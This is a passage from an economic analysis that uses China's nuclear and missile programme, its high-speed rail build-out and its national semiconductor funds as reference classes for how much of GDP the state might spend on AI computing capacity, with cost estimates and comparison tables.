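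Historians disagree about how much the Soviet contribution mattered. Shen and Xia point to Soviet plants, training and equipment, and argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without them. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the split put the programme on a successful path that it would probably have missed had it kept relying on Moscow, because Chinese scientists gained skills by working alone. Both arguments could be right. China started with a partly built industry, some of it built at Soviet expense, which is the important point for a forecaster.

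The results came quickly after that.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | First atomic bomb, equivalent to about 22,000 tons of TNT (22 kilotons) |
| 1966 | First test of a missile carrying a nuclear weapon |
| 28 December 1966 | First hydrogen device, with a deliberately reduced yield of 122 kilotons |
| 17 June 1967 | Full-size hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft, 3,300 kilotons |
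| 1970 | First satellite |

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, which releases much more energy. China went from one to the other in two years and two months, faster than any other country. The hydrogen bomb's designers had little to work with. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reports that they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and found only one useful sentence, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a "brilliant idea" but did not explain it.

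For much of 1965, China's weapon designers tried to enlarge a Soviet design that wrapped layers of fusion fuel and uranium around an atomic bomb. The design grew heavier, but fusion still supplied too little of its energy. In September the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to run calculations on a computer. They worked in shifts around the clock for nearly 100 days and checked results by hand because the machine was unreliable. A programmer mistakenly entered 20 times too much fusion fuel, and the calculation gave an explosion of three megatons. The group took this as a sign that the fuel had to be much denser. Yu worked out how to compress it with the energy of an atomic bomb, and calculations in early November confirmed that the idea could work.

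### How the state ran it

Marshal Nie Rongzhen ran the weapons programme from 1958 to 1970 as head of a defence science commission that reported directly to the Party's top political and military bodies. The Second Ministry of Machine Building built and operated the nuclear industry. In November 1962 the leadership added a Central Special Commission to speed up work on the first bomb. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and its other members were seven vice premiers and seven ministers, who controlled the supplies the programme needed from the rest of the economy.

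The programme's guidelines of July 1958 stated that any other national project would "have to take second place". In 1956, the government had already raised funding for advanced weapons while cutting its total spending and its military budget. The state's science budget grew more than sixfold that year, to almost $100 million, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article in a defence journal. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) explains that China also put missiles ahead of aircraft, partly because its bombers could not reach Moscow or Washington, and that its aircraft industry suffered as a result.

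Many of the leading scientists had trained abroad. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had been a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States deported him in 1955 during its anti-communist purges. About 100 other Western-trained specialists who returned around the same time helped found the space industry. Wang Ganchang, who led the experimental work on the bomb, had earned his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission. Qian also brought American management methods. In 1962 he recommended putting every task into one flow chart, a scheduling technique from the US Navy's Polaris missile programme.

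Nie left technical decisions to the scientists and wrote this into a set of rules, the Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work. The defence-journal article credits this autonomy for much of the programme's success and claims that Beijing never imposed arbitrary deadlines. Zhang's account contradicts the claim about deadlines. When the minister in charge said in November 1964 that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years, Zhou replied that five was too many, and Mao thought even three too slow. In 1967 the designers brought the full-size test forward by three months to beat France. Still, Beijing seems to have let the scientists decide how to meet a deadline, and that freedom probably mattered most.

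Nie and Zhou also protected the programme from Mao's political campaigns, with mixed success. In the anti-rightist campaign of 1957, officials branded 30% of Peking University's physics graduates as rightists and sent them to the countryside. During the Cultural Revolution, Nie travelled to one department to stop soldiers from persecuting its scientists, and Zhou shielded others. But Yao Tongbin, a leading missile engineer, died in the violence. The upheaval also delayed the design of the first hydrogen device, and the weapons institute, the Ninth Academy, did not settle it until November 1966. Yu Min later said the delay would have been much longer if a deputy minister had not approved the new design in December 1965, months before the Cultural Revolution began.

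### What it cost

Cost estimates for the nuclear part of the programme range from $250 million to $6.8 billion. Three are worth examining because their origins are at least roughly clear.

In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, a US Army War College essay, Barnett (1966) estimated that the programme cost $2.5 billion from 1957 to 1964, with annual costs reaching $470 million by the end. Barnett, an army engineer, listed the operations needed to make a bomb, matched them to the facilities that China was known or thought to have, and estimated what each would have cost to build and run in the United States. China's gross national product (GNP, almost the same as GDP for China) totalled about $340 billion over those eight years, according to Barnett's source. By these estimates, the programme took an average of 0.7% of GNP over the period, and 1.1% in 1964.

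This is probably too high for a programme of that scope. Barnett deliberately raised the operating costs to cover items missing from the list. The total also includes equipment for separating uranium with magnets, because Barnett assumed that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou could not have produced enough uranium in time. No one had reported a large magnetic separation facility, and according to later histories, the uranium came from Lanzhou.

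In *Costing Nuclear Programs*, the CIA analyst Alan Smith also reasoned from Western plants, but he had aerial photographs. If a reactor in a photograph looked like a French one that had cost $16 million, Smith estimated its cost at $15 million to $20 million. Adding up the sites gave an investment of at least $500 million to $600 million by late 1964, including Soviet grants. Smith then assumed that investment was the same share of total spending as in Western programmes, which implied total spending of about $1 billion, or 0.3% of GNP.

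That method depends on knowing what is inside a building. The reactor in this example was supposedly at Baotou, but Zhang's history describes a production line for fusion fuel there, and the nuclear ministry reported in July 1965 that it still had no plutonium, the main product of such reactors. Smith may therefore have priced the wrong kind of plant. He also warned that a programme's cost at American prices is a poor guide to its burden on another economy. France's enrichment plant, for example, was costing 25% to 50% more than a comparable American one, and China had much less industry to draw on than France. The Chinese figure was based partly on French plants, so its similarity to the roughly $1.1 billion France had spent before its first test is little evidence that it is right, though Smith took some comfort from it.

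The third figure, 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, is usually credited to *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the standard history by John Lewis and Xue Litai. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* repeats it as the programme's overall cost, without a breakdown. The official GDP series used above for the Third Front adds up to about 1,230 billion yuan for 1955 to 1964, so the programme's cost averaged 0.9% of GDP. The cost is in 1957 prices and GDP is in each year's prices, but correcting for this would probably change the share only slightly, because state-set prices moved so little.

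| Estimate | Method | Cost | Output over the period | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Comparison with Western plants, using photographs | about $1 billion | $340 billion | 0.3% |
| Barnett | US cost of known and assumed facilities | $2.5 billion | $340 billion | 0.7% |
| Lewis and Xue | Total in yuan, 1957 prices | 10.7 billion yuan | 1,230 billion yuan | 0.9% |

The yuan figure is the most useful for this purpose because it avoids converting American costs into Chinese ones. The share of output it implies, however, depends on how output is measured. Western economists of the 1960s thought the Chinese economy was smaller than the official series now shows. Dividing the 10.7 billion yuan by Barnett's GNP total, converted at the same $0.40 to the yuan, gives 1.3%. That overstates the share, since Barnett's total leaves out 1955 and 1956, but the true share could still be slightly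 above 1%.

The CIA's *Cost of the Program*, a secret paper from the mid-1960s, gives a much larger figure of around 10% of GNP, but this covers all military and related spending, including the ordinary army, navy and air force. On Barnett's figures, the nuclear programme was about a ninth of that.

Neither Barnett nor Smith included missiles, and both estimates stop in 1964, six years before the satellite. The 10.7 billion yuan may also exclude missiles, since writers usually quote it as the cost of the nuclear programme. The omission could be large, because the CIA expected that developing, deploying and maintaining even a crude delivery system would cost China more than producing the warheads. If missiles and the satellite cost as much as the nuclear work, the whole programme would have taken a little under 2% of GDP. This guess is probably high, because China deployed its first medium-range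 missiles only in 1966 and had no intercontinental ones until 1981.

The share probably did not rise much in the later years. If nuclear spending had stayed at Barnett's $470 million a year, it would have been 0.6% of GDP in 1966–70. The Third Front's total may already include part of this money, because much of the nuclear industry was in the same regions, so adding the two programmes' shares could count some plants twice.

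A reasonable range for the reference class is 1% to 2% of GDP for the whole programme, with the nuclear part at or just below 1%. For a decade, the nuclear part alone took a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, which was 0.4%. France, which was much richer, spent 0.6% of GNP on its civil and military nuclear programmes in 1960 and 1.1% in 1964, so a share near 1% was not unusual for a country building its first nuclear force.

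### The cost in people and materials

The CIA paper argued that the money mattered less than the people and materials. Accounts in yuan don't reflect most of this, because the state set salaries and did not raise them for scarce skills. If the programme employed 1,000 scientists at 2,000 yuan a year each, their pay would come to 2 million yuan, or 0.2% of an annual budget of 1 billion. Losing those scientists could still cripple the country's other laboratories.

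The CIA's numbers suggest that this was close to what happened. A study it cited found that a nuclear programme like China's needed about 150 physicists, 325 chemists, 125 metallurgists and 1,200 engineers. By mid-1965 the CIA could identify 147 physicists, 313 chemists and 90 metallurgists who had trained abroad and returned to China. China had also produced about 800,000 science, technology and medical graduates since 1949, but only a few hundred of them had reached doctoral level. The nuclear programme alone could have used nearly all of the foreign-trained physicists and chemists, and the missile programme needed scientists too. The CIA did not know how many worked on weapons, but it thought that a very large part of the country's best talent did.

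It gave several examples of the damage. The programme competed with the chemical industry for engineers and high-quality equipment, which held back fertiliser production. Two of the largest steelworks had not worked properly for five years because nobody in China could design and build the precision rolling mills they needed. Good scientists had also left teaching, so China might end up with fewer researchers than if it had put less effort into the weapons.

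The steelworks is one of the weaker examples, because its troubles dated from the Soviet withdrawal and might have occurred even if China had built no bomb. The CIA also had little access to Chinese laboratories. But Zhou Enlai told visitors in November 1964 that the nuclear effort had put an enormous burden on the economy, and the programme's rules gave it first choice of people. The CIA's main point, that 1% of GDP greatly understates what China gave up, is therefore convincing.

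The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward makes the bomb's cost harder to defend, but China could not really have exchanged the bomb for fertiliser plants. Barnett calculated that $2.5 billion would have bought enough foreign plants to produce 14.4 million tons of fertiliser a year, more than four times China's output in 1964. Used well, that fertiliser could have raised the grain harvest by 36 million tons, or about a fifth. But China needed foreign currency to buy the plants, and by an estimate that Barnett quotes, it was spending only about $140 million a year on machinery and plant from non-communist countries. At that rate, $2.5 billion would have taken 18 years to spend. Most of the bomb's cost was Chinese labour, steel and electricity, which foreign suppliers would not have accepted as payment. Many of the plants would also have opened only after the famine.

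A fairer charge is that the government kept the programme going at close to full priority while people starved. The CIA thought the leadership had protected advanced weapons work from the crisis between late 1960 and early 1962, and expected it to do so again in another famine. The protection was incomplete, since some of the programme's own staff were starving. But the collapsing economy and the departure of the Soviet experts gave the leaders an obvious chance to postpone the bomb, and they kept going because they had decided it was essential to the country's survival.

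### Why it worked, and how AI differs

The CIA concluded that China had enough skilled people to make progress towards almost any narrow objective, but that progress elsewhere would then be very slow. The bomb suited a country in that position because the goal was clear, other countries had already shown that it was possible, and China needed only a few weapons.

China's bomb planners had a precise goal, and a test could show whether they had met it. In 1965 they defined a hydrogen bomb as a device that exploded with the force of more than a million tons of TNT and got more than 30% of its energy from fusion. They aimed for a warhead of that power weighing about one ton, and everyone from the uranium mines to the computer room could plan backwards from that target. AI has no comparable fixed target. A government could order its laboratories to match a particular American model, but by the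 time they did, the Americans would probably have released a better one.

Because China knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, it did not need years to decide whether to try to build one. Its designers also got hints from foreign weapons. One of them noticed in foreign magazines that American and Soviet warheads looked like long cylinders rather than large balls, which suggested that the layered Soviet design was wrong. A Chinese AI programme would have a bigger advantage of this kind while it was catching up, because it could study published research and use its rivals' products. If it aimed to build something that nobody had built, it would lose this advantage, and planners would have to decide how much to spend without knowing whether any amount would be enough.

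The third condition differs most. Mao said in 1965 that China's atomic bombs "will not be too many", because their purpose was to frighten enemies and give China confidence. The factory built two live hydrogen bombs for the June 1967 test, one of them a spare. A second hundred bombs would have added much less to China's security than the first few did. The value of additional computing power falls more slowly, because a developer can use it to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users at once. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run.

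The bomb was a goal that China had to reach only once, whereas AI computing capacity has to keep growing. After the first test, China knew how to make a bomb, and that knowledge did not wear out. As the economy grew, the same spending became a smaller share of GDP. With AI compute, the state is paying for equipment, which ages. A government that owned computing equipment worth 500 billion yuan, a quarter of which became obsolete each year, would have to spend 125 billion yuan a year to keep the stock constant. To increase the stock by half each year, it would have to spend 375 billion in the first year, 563 billion in the second and 844 billion in the third. In an economy of China's present size, that is a rise from 0.3% of GDP to 0.6% in two years. Better chips would reduce the cost of a given amount of computing, but rivals would be buying better chips too.

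Part of the nuclear programme was open-ended too, because China needed missiles with longer range and warheads that could survive an attack, and it went on paying for them long after 1970. Hecker describes China today as moving towards near-parity with the United States and Russia, which requires far more weapons than Mao had in mind. AI could also prove more like the bomb than it now appears, if some level of ability gave a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first. A government that believed this might spend a very high share of GDP for a few years, expecting to cut back afterwards. If China's government does not believe it, the 1% to 2% that China spent on its weapons is better evidence of what it would pay to reach a fixed goal than of how long it would pay for a capacity with no natural end.

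## High-speed rail since 2004: two decades of building on borrowed money

China has been building high-speed railways for two decades, longer than the Third Front or the nuclear and missile programme lasted, and without the threat of war as a motive. Investment in all railways peaked at 2.1% of GDP in 2010 and was still 0.64% in 2025. High-speed lines probably accounted for about half of that investment. Loans and bonds supplied much of the money, whereas the state budget paid for most of the Third Front. The railways are therefore a better guide to how Beijing would pay for a large programme today.

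### From a plan for 12,000 kilometres to a network of 50,000

In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a plan for 12,000 km of fast passenger lines by 2020, four running north–south and four east–west. Most would run beside main lines that were already full or nearly full. Moving passengers off these older lines would make room for freight, which was growing by about 7.5% a year. *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), gives this plan much of the credit for the speed of construction. The government revised the plan only upwards, so builders and equipment makers could safely invest years ahead.

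Planners had also considered magnetic levitation. A 30 km trial line to Shanghai's Pudong airport opened in 2002 and worked well, but it was very expensive and its trains could not run on ordinary track. Planners chose conventional rails and bought trains from European and Japanese makers, who had to share their designs with Chinese factories to enter the market. Japan's Kawasaki helped a Chinese firm produce 60 trains, and by 2008 the firm was building new versions without Kawasaki. When the first of these trains entered service in 2007, the railways minister, Liu Zhijun, announced that China was making 70% of their components, according to Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?*. Liu had a reason to exaggerate, but Chinese factories did learn quickly. Their trains now cost a third to a half as much as foreign ones.

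The first line built for 350 km/h opened between Beijing and Tianjin in August 2008 and carried more than 16 million passengers in its first full year. Three months after it opened, the government announced a 4 trillion yuan stimulus against the global financial crisis. The government could spend quickly on railways because the routes were already planned and local governments wanted them. Railway investment doubled from 417 billion yuan in 2008 to 843 billion in 2010, according to ministry figures in SMM's *China Annual Railway Investment to Fall to RMB 500 Billion* (2011).

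The boom ended in 2011. The Party removed railway minister Liu Zhijun for corruption in February, and in July two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The official inquiry blamed flawed design and sloppy management, and the government admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly (Yang and Cao, 2012, *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*). The railway ministry was already short of money, and the crash made lenders doubt that it could repay its debts. According to SMM, the ministry postponed more than 80% of the projects under construction and could not get commercial bank loans until the state arranged over 200 billion yuan of support. Investment fell by 30% in a year.

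The cutback did not last. The ministry planned to spend 500 billion yuan in 2012, according to China Daily's *China to spend less on railway construction in '12* (2011), but spent 631 billion. Business Recorder reported that Beijing had cut its railway plan for 2011 to 2015 from 2.8 trillion yuan to 2.3 trillion. Yet investment in just four of those years came to more than 2.8 trillion, though the plan may have covered only construction. In 2018 the national railway company set a target of 732 billion yuan, which *China Railway Corp. Slows Spending on Rail Projects* (Mo, 2018) reported as a slowdown, but investment that year was again about 800 billion.

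The network has also outgrown its targets. A revised 2016 plan aimed for 38,000 km of high-speed line by 2025 and 45,000 km by 2030. By the end of 2025 China had more than 50,000 km, according to Xinhua's *China's railway fixed-asset investment up 2.6 pct in first five months* (2026), and the railway company now expects about 60,000 km by 2030. A forecast based on official plans would have underestimated both the spending and the length of the network.

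### Railway investment as a share of GDP

The table below compares each year's railway investment with the statistics bureau's first estimate of GDP. Its other sources are SteelOrbis' *Overall fixed asset investment in China's railways up 7% in 2012* (2013), a reposted news report, *China invested $125b in railway development in 2015* (2016), Chinascope's *China's Railway Investment Reaches Record High Despite Mounting Debt Concerns*, and Li's *China's Rail Spending to Set Annual Record* (2025). The series has no figure for 2013, and its figures for 2014, 2018 and 2019 are approximate.

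| Year | Railway investment (billion yuan) | GDP (trillion yuan) | Share of GDP | Source for investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 417 | 30.1 | 1.39% | SMM |
| 2009 | 705 | 33.5 | 2.10% | SMM |
| 2010 | 843 | 39.8 | 2.12% | SMM |
| 2011 | 590 | 47.2 | 1.25% | SteelOrbis |
| 2012 | 631 | 51.9 | 1.22% | SteelOrbis |
| 2014 | about 800 | 63.6 | 1.3% | Mo |
| 2015 | 824 | 67.7 | 1.22% | *China invested $125b in railway development in 2015* |
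| 2016 | 802 | 74.4 | 1.08% | Mo |
| 2017 | 801 | 82.7 | 0.97% | Mo |
| 2018 | about 802 | 90.0 | 0.9% | Chinascope |
| 2019 | about 802 | 99.1 | 0.8% | Chinascope |
| 2020 | 782 | 101.6 | 0.77% | Chinascope |
| 2021 | 749 | 114.4 | 0.65% | Li |
| 2022 | 711 | 121.0 | 0.59% | Li |
| 2023 | 765 | 126.1 | 0.61% | Li |
| 2024 | 851 | 134.9 | 0.63% | Li |
| 2025 | 902 | 140.2 | 0.64% | Xinhua |

Investment in the peak year, 2010, was therefore 2.1% of GDP. This uses the GDP figure of 39.8 trillion yuan from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2010年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2011), the official statistical report for 2010. The bureau later raised that figure to about 41.2 trillion, which lowers the share only to 2.05%. If investment in 2013 was halfway between the 2012 and 2014 levels, the share averaged 0.9% from 2008 to 2025.

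Railway spending was already 1.4% of GDP in 2008, so the stimulus added about 0.7% of GDP a year at its height. That increase, which took two years, is the better measure of how much spending the government can add quickly.

Rail investment fell as a share of GDP after 2014 mainly because the economy grew. Investment was about 800 billion yuan in both 2014 and 2019, but it fell from 1.3% of GDP to 0.8%. The 2025 total was the highest ever in yuan, but as a share of GDP it was less than a third of the peak. A government can thus keep an industry fully employed for years while the burden on the economy shrinks, as long as the industry does not need to grow.

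Discussions of the railway boom also cite a much larger figure, 7% to 9% of GDP, but it covers all transport, including roads, ports and airports. Railways accounted for about a quarter of it. The figure comes from Lu Dadao, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose 2025 essay is translated in Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says leading economic geographer*. Lu also puts investment in high-speed rail at 700 billion yuan in 2009, but the ministry reported almost exactly that amount for all railways.

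### How much went to high-speed lines

Railway investment includes freight lines, ordinary passenger lines, trains and other equipment as well as high-speed lines. In 2012, construction made up 519 billion yuan of the 631 billion total. China does not publish a yearly series for high-speed lines alone, so their share has to be estimated from their length and cost.

Lawrence and colleagues found that, across 60 projects, lines designed for 350 km/h cost an average of 139 million yuan per kilometre, compared with 114 million for 250 km/h and 104 million for 200 km/h. At the end of 2017 China had about 10,000 km of the fastest lines and 15,000 km of the slower ones, which gives an overall average of roughly 120 million yuan per kilometre. At that average, a network of 50,000 km would have cost 6 trillion yuan, or 0.4% of GDP from 2005 to 2025.

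That is probably too low, because building costs have risen and many of the newer lines cross mountains. Lu gives about 200 million yuan per kilometre for 350 km/h lines on the eastern plains, 300 million in hilly country and up to 500 million in the southwest, but warns that these numbers are only indicative. At an average of 200 million, the network would have cost 10 trillion yuan, or 0.65% of GDP. On the same assumptions, the 2,862 km that opened in 2025 would have cost 340 billion to 570 billion yuan, or 0.25% to 0.4% of that year's GDP, though the builders spent much of this money in earlier years.

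Peak spending on high-speed rail is harder to estimate. Lawrence and colleagues report that China invested about 2.5 trillion yuan from 2005 onwards in the high-speed lines that were running by the end of 2015. This is about 45% of all railway investment between 2008 and 2015. If high-speed lines took the same share in 2010, they cost almost 1% of GDP that year. The true figure may be higher, since the 2.5 trillion leaves out lines still under construction in 2015. A reasonable range for the peak is 1% to 1.5% of GDP, and the peak cannot have been more than 2.1%.

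### Who put up the money

A joint venture between the national railway company and the provinces usually owns each line. The partners typically provide half the cost as equity, with the provinces often contributing land instead of cash. The venture borrows the rest, mostly from national and provincial development banks.

The equity is partly borrowed too, because the railway company raises money for its stakes by selling construction bonds. Suppose a line costs 10 billion yuan. The venture borrows 5 billion, the railway company puts in 3 billion from bonds, and the province provides land worth 2 billion. Borrowing then covers 80% of the cost, although the venture's own accounts show debt of only 50%.

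The Ministry of Railways did this borrowing until 2013, when the government split it into a regulator and the company now called China State Railway Group. The group owed 6.2 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, or 63.5% of its assets, according to Chinascope. That equals 4.6% of China's GDP. The debt covers the whole railway business, including ordinary lines, so Lu is wrong to call a similar figure for 2023 entirely high-speed debt.

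The railway group's debt has grown more slowly than the economy. Lu cites a total of 5.57 trillion yuan for 2020, or 5.5% of that year's GDP. The debt rose by about 0.6 trillion over the next four years, while railway investment totaled 3.07 trillion. The rest of that investment must have come from other sources, such as local governments, the central budget and the railway's own income. Local governments also borrow heavily, so the group's accounts do not show everything the country owes for its railways.

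Borrowing lets the state build without first raising taxes or cutting other programmes, but it gives lenders some influence over the pace, a constraint Mao's planners did not face. When banks lost confidence in 2011, construction almost stopped. But the state restored the railway's credit within months, because it controls the largest banks and backed the ministry's debts.

### Why some lines can repay their loans and others cannot

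Whether a line can repay its loans depends mostly on how many people use it and what they pay. On the 350 km/h lines in 2016, Lawrence and colleagues calculate, the average passenger paid 0.50 yuan per kilometre and running the train cost 0.23 yuan, which left 0.27. Each kilometre of line cost about 130 million yuan to build and 2.3 million a year to maintain. If a 20-year loan at 5% covered half the building cost, interest and repayment would each add 3.25 million yuan in the first year. A line could then cover all its costs if:

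Passengers a year = (2.3 million + 3.25 million + 3.25 million) ÷ 0.27 ≈ 33 million

This is the number of people who must travel over an average kilometre of the line, counting both directions. A 250 km/h line costs a little less to build and maintain, but its passengers paid only 0.28 yuan per kilometre, and 0.19 yuan of that went on running the train. It would therefore need about 85 million passengers a year. The line between Tokyo and Osaka carries about 95 million, and no high-speed line in Europe carries more than 20 million.

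Few Chinese lines met these conditions in 2016. Of the fifteen 300–350 km/h lines in the study, nine could pay the interest on their loans, and five of those could also repay the principal. Of sixteen slower lines, only five could pay for trains and maintenance, and none could also pay interest.

The government had largely chosen this result, because it barely changed fares between 2007 and 2016 while average urban income more than doubled. When the railway raised fares on one busy coastal line by an average of more than 23% in 2017, demand hardly fell. A line's finances also improve with age, as the venture pays down its loan and inflation reduces the real value of the rest. At 2016 traffic levels, eight of the fifteen faster lines would be able to fully service their debts ten years after opening.

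### The World Bank's 8% return

Lawrence and colleagues estimate that the high-speed network in service at the end of 2015 would earn an economic return of 8% a year. Unlike a financial return, this counts the benefits to everyone, including passengers. They counted costs and benefits up to 2045 and compared the network with a scenario in which China instead expanded its ordinary railways to meet a smaller increase in demand. The table gives their estimates in 2015 yuan, discounted at 7% a year.

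| Item | Value (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Construction | −3,367 |
| Ordinary railway construction put off | 442 |
| Passengers' time saved | 2,209 |
| Operating costs saved | 889 |
| Track maintenance | −465 |
| Benefits from new trips | 473 |
| Greenhouse gases | −126 |
| Fewer road accidents and less congestion | 11 |
| Regional development | 596 |
| Total | 662 |

Saved time is by far the largest benefit. The study values an hour of business travel at the traveller's wage and an hour of other travel at a third of it, and assumes both values rise with incomes. If time savings are worth half as much, the return falls to 5.8%. The estimate of regional benefits is less well supported, because the study just adds 20% to the other benefits, based on research in other countries. Without the regional benefits, the return is 6.8%.

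The return depends most on traffic. Each kilometre of the network carried an average of 23 million passengers in 2015. The return would be about 5% at 15 million passengers a year, zero at 7 million, and negative at 5 million.

The World Bank is not disinterested, since it helped to finance some 2,600 km of these lines, and the study builds on a report by a Chinese railway design company. The study also presents its estimate as preliminary. But its assumptions are stated, and the return stays positive when each of the main benefits is reduced. The bigger problem is that the study covers only the network as it stood at the end of 2015, about 19,000 km of line, and so leaves out more than 60% of today's network.

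### The case that China built too much

When China had 9,000 km of high-speed line, less than a fifth of its present network, the OECD working paper *The Financial and Economic Assessment of China's High Speed Rail Investments* found that most lines outside the richest regions were performing much worse than expected. It argued that ordinary Chinese people's time was still worth too little, by European standards, to justify such expensive trains. That objection has weakened as incomes have risen. Zhao Jian, an economist at Beijing Jiaotong University, has long argued that passenger-only lines burden the railway with debt but carry no freight. The World Bank answers that they free space for freight on the old tracks, so its calculation includes 442 billion yuan of postponed construction.

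In a 2025 essay, Lu accepts the main routes, such as Beijing–Shanghai and Beijing–Guangzhou, and some lines to border regions, but criticizes the later expansion, when officials promised high-speed rail to all 293 of China's prefecture-level cities. Lu counts more than 100 lines shorter than 300 km, many with few passengers, and thinks slower trains or buses would have been good enough. One station in Hainan province stood unused for eight years because officials expected fewer than 100 passengers a day. Another, in Hubei, cost 120 million yuan and has fewer daily passengers than staff.

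Several of Lu's examples come second-hand from online reports, and the estimate that high-speed rail loses at least 100 billion yuan a year is a guess. But other accounts support the general picture. Chinascope reports at least 26 idle stations and says profitable lines make up only 5% of the network.

The World Bank and Lu can both be right because returns on individual lines differ widely from the average. Suppose a network has two lines of equal length, one carrying 41 million passengers a year and the other 5 million. The average is 23 million, the same as China's in 2015, and the network would earn about 8% by the World Bank's estimates. But the second line alone would lose money for the country as well as for the railway.

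Lu's count of loss-making lines also does not measure their economic return. A low fare reduces the railway's revenue but saves passengers the same amount, so it makes little difference to the economic return. In the World Bank study, the slower lines had a financial return of only 0.2% but an economic return of about 6%. Lu's count therefore does not prove that most of the loss-making lines were a mistake.

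The good and bad lines don't divide neatly between the coast and the interior. The World Bank put the economic return on the line from Guiyang, in one of China's poorest provinces, to Guangzhou at 18%. But *Connecting up the country* (Wain-Williams, 2026) quotes the economist John Gibson, who argues that inland regions have too few people to fill the trains and that a fast line may even help people leave a declining region. Quiet lines can still bring passengers to busy ones. After engineers connected the isolated Zhengzhou–Xi'an line to the Beijing–Guangzhou line, its traffic rose by 43%.

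On balance, the evidence suggests that the main lines built by 2015 were worth building, but that many of the short lines added since were not. Beijing has kept building despite this. According to Mo, it told critics of the railway's debt that the lines were not meant to make a profit. The latest plans extend further into the west, where demand is weaker. Poor returns alone would therefore probably not stop a national AI effort that the leadership considered important.

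### What a data-centre programme could copy

China builds high-speed lines for about two-thirds of the cost elsewhere, even though many run largely on viaducts or through tunnels. Low wages explain part of the difference. Standard designs also let contractors move the same crews and bridge-building machines from one project to the next, spreading the cost of the machines over many lines. Construction usually starts less than a year after the feasibility study begins. A state that wanted dozens of large data centres could similarly repeat one design for the halls, cooling and power supply. Provinces could provide the land, and state banks could provide the credit.

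But the savings would apply mostly to buildings and power equipment, and chips account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Copying foreign technology would also be harder. Foreign train makers handed over their designs to win Chinese orders, whereas the United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China.

Provincial involvement also has a drawback. Local governments often put stations on empty land outside the city, then sold the surrounding plots to developers. At least 139 cities planned a new district around a high-speed station. Officials could have similar reasons to want a site in the national computing network that Beijing is now planning. A remote data centre is more useful than a remote station because customers can reach it by cable, but it could still have too few customers.

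### Track lasts for decades, chips for a few years

The World Bank study includes 30 years of benefits from the railways, plus a value for another 20 years of use. AI chips age much faster, so an equally expensive stock of them is far harder to maintain.

A high-speed network that cost 6 trillion yuan and lasted 50 years would cost an average of 120 billion yuan a year to replace, or 0.09% of China's present GDP. If the state instead owned 6 trillion yuan of chips that lasted five years, replacing them would cost 1.2 trillion a year, or 0.86% of GDP. China's railway builders could therefore spend nearly all their money on extending the network, while a chip programme of that size would have to spend more than China's entire current railway investment just to replace old chips.

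Borrowing for chips is also harder than borrowing for rail, because the loan has to be repaid before the chips wear out or become obsolete. A 100 billion yuan loan at 5% costs 10 billion in the first year if it is repaid over 20 years, half of it interest, and 25 billion if it is repaid over five. A lender could agree to wait longer, but the borrower would then be paying for equipment that no longer earned much.

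The short life of chips also makes it riskier to build ahead of demand. A railway that opens too early may still fill up ten years later as cities grow, but chips that stand idle for three or four years lose most of their value.

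## The national semiconductor funds since 2014: large sums, small shares of GDP

China's national chip funds have raised about 687 billion yuan ($103 billion) since 2014, less than the country invested in railways in 2025 alone. Even if the funds had spent all of it by the end of 2025, their spending would have averaged under 0.06% of GDP, roughly a tenth of the share spent on high-speed lines. Of the four programmes, though, they are the closest in subject to AI compute.

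### How the Big Fund works

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is a guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that buys stakes in firms in favoured industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) reports that Chinese officials had set up 1,741 of these funds by early 2020. They are supposed to earn a return as well as serve industrial policy. Unlike a grant programme, a guidance fund can sell its shares later and use the money again.

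The Big Fund has had three phases, each a separate company with its own shareholders. Phase I's shareholders are listed in *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026), a stock-exchange filing by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest maker of chips that other firms design. The Ministry of Finance holds 36.5%, the investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank 22.3% and the state tobacco monopoly 11.1%. Most of the rest belongs to city investment companies and state telecoms firms.

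The ministry's share has been smaller since then. It put 22.5 billion yuan into Phase II, about 11% of the total, according to Saleem's *China Launches a $29 Billion Fund to Fight U.S. Semiconductor Dominance*. It holds 17.4% of Phase III, or 60 billion yuan, according to TechNode (2024). Over the three phases, the finance ministry has promised about 119 billion yuan, a sixth of the money.

Phase III also brought in commercial banks for the first time. The six largest, all state-owned, promised 114 billion yuan, a third of the fund. The Daily Upside, citing the *Financial Times*, says the fund had struggled to raise money from local governments and state firms, which were suffering from the weak economy. According to *商业银行首度亮相!六大行出资1140亿元入股大基金三期*, a report by 鄒 for a Chinese financial news agency, new banking rules also helped. From January 2024, regulators cut the risk weight on such shareholdings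 from 400% to 250%. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a stake of 21.5 billion yuan would have required 6.9 billion of capital under the old rule and requires 4.3 billion under the new one.

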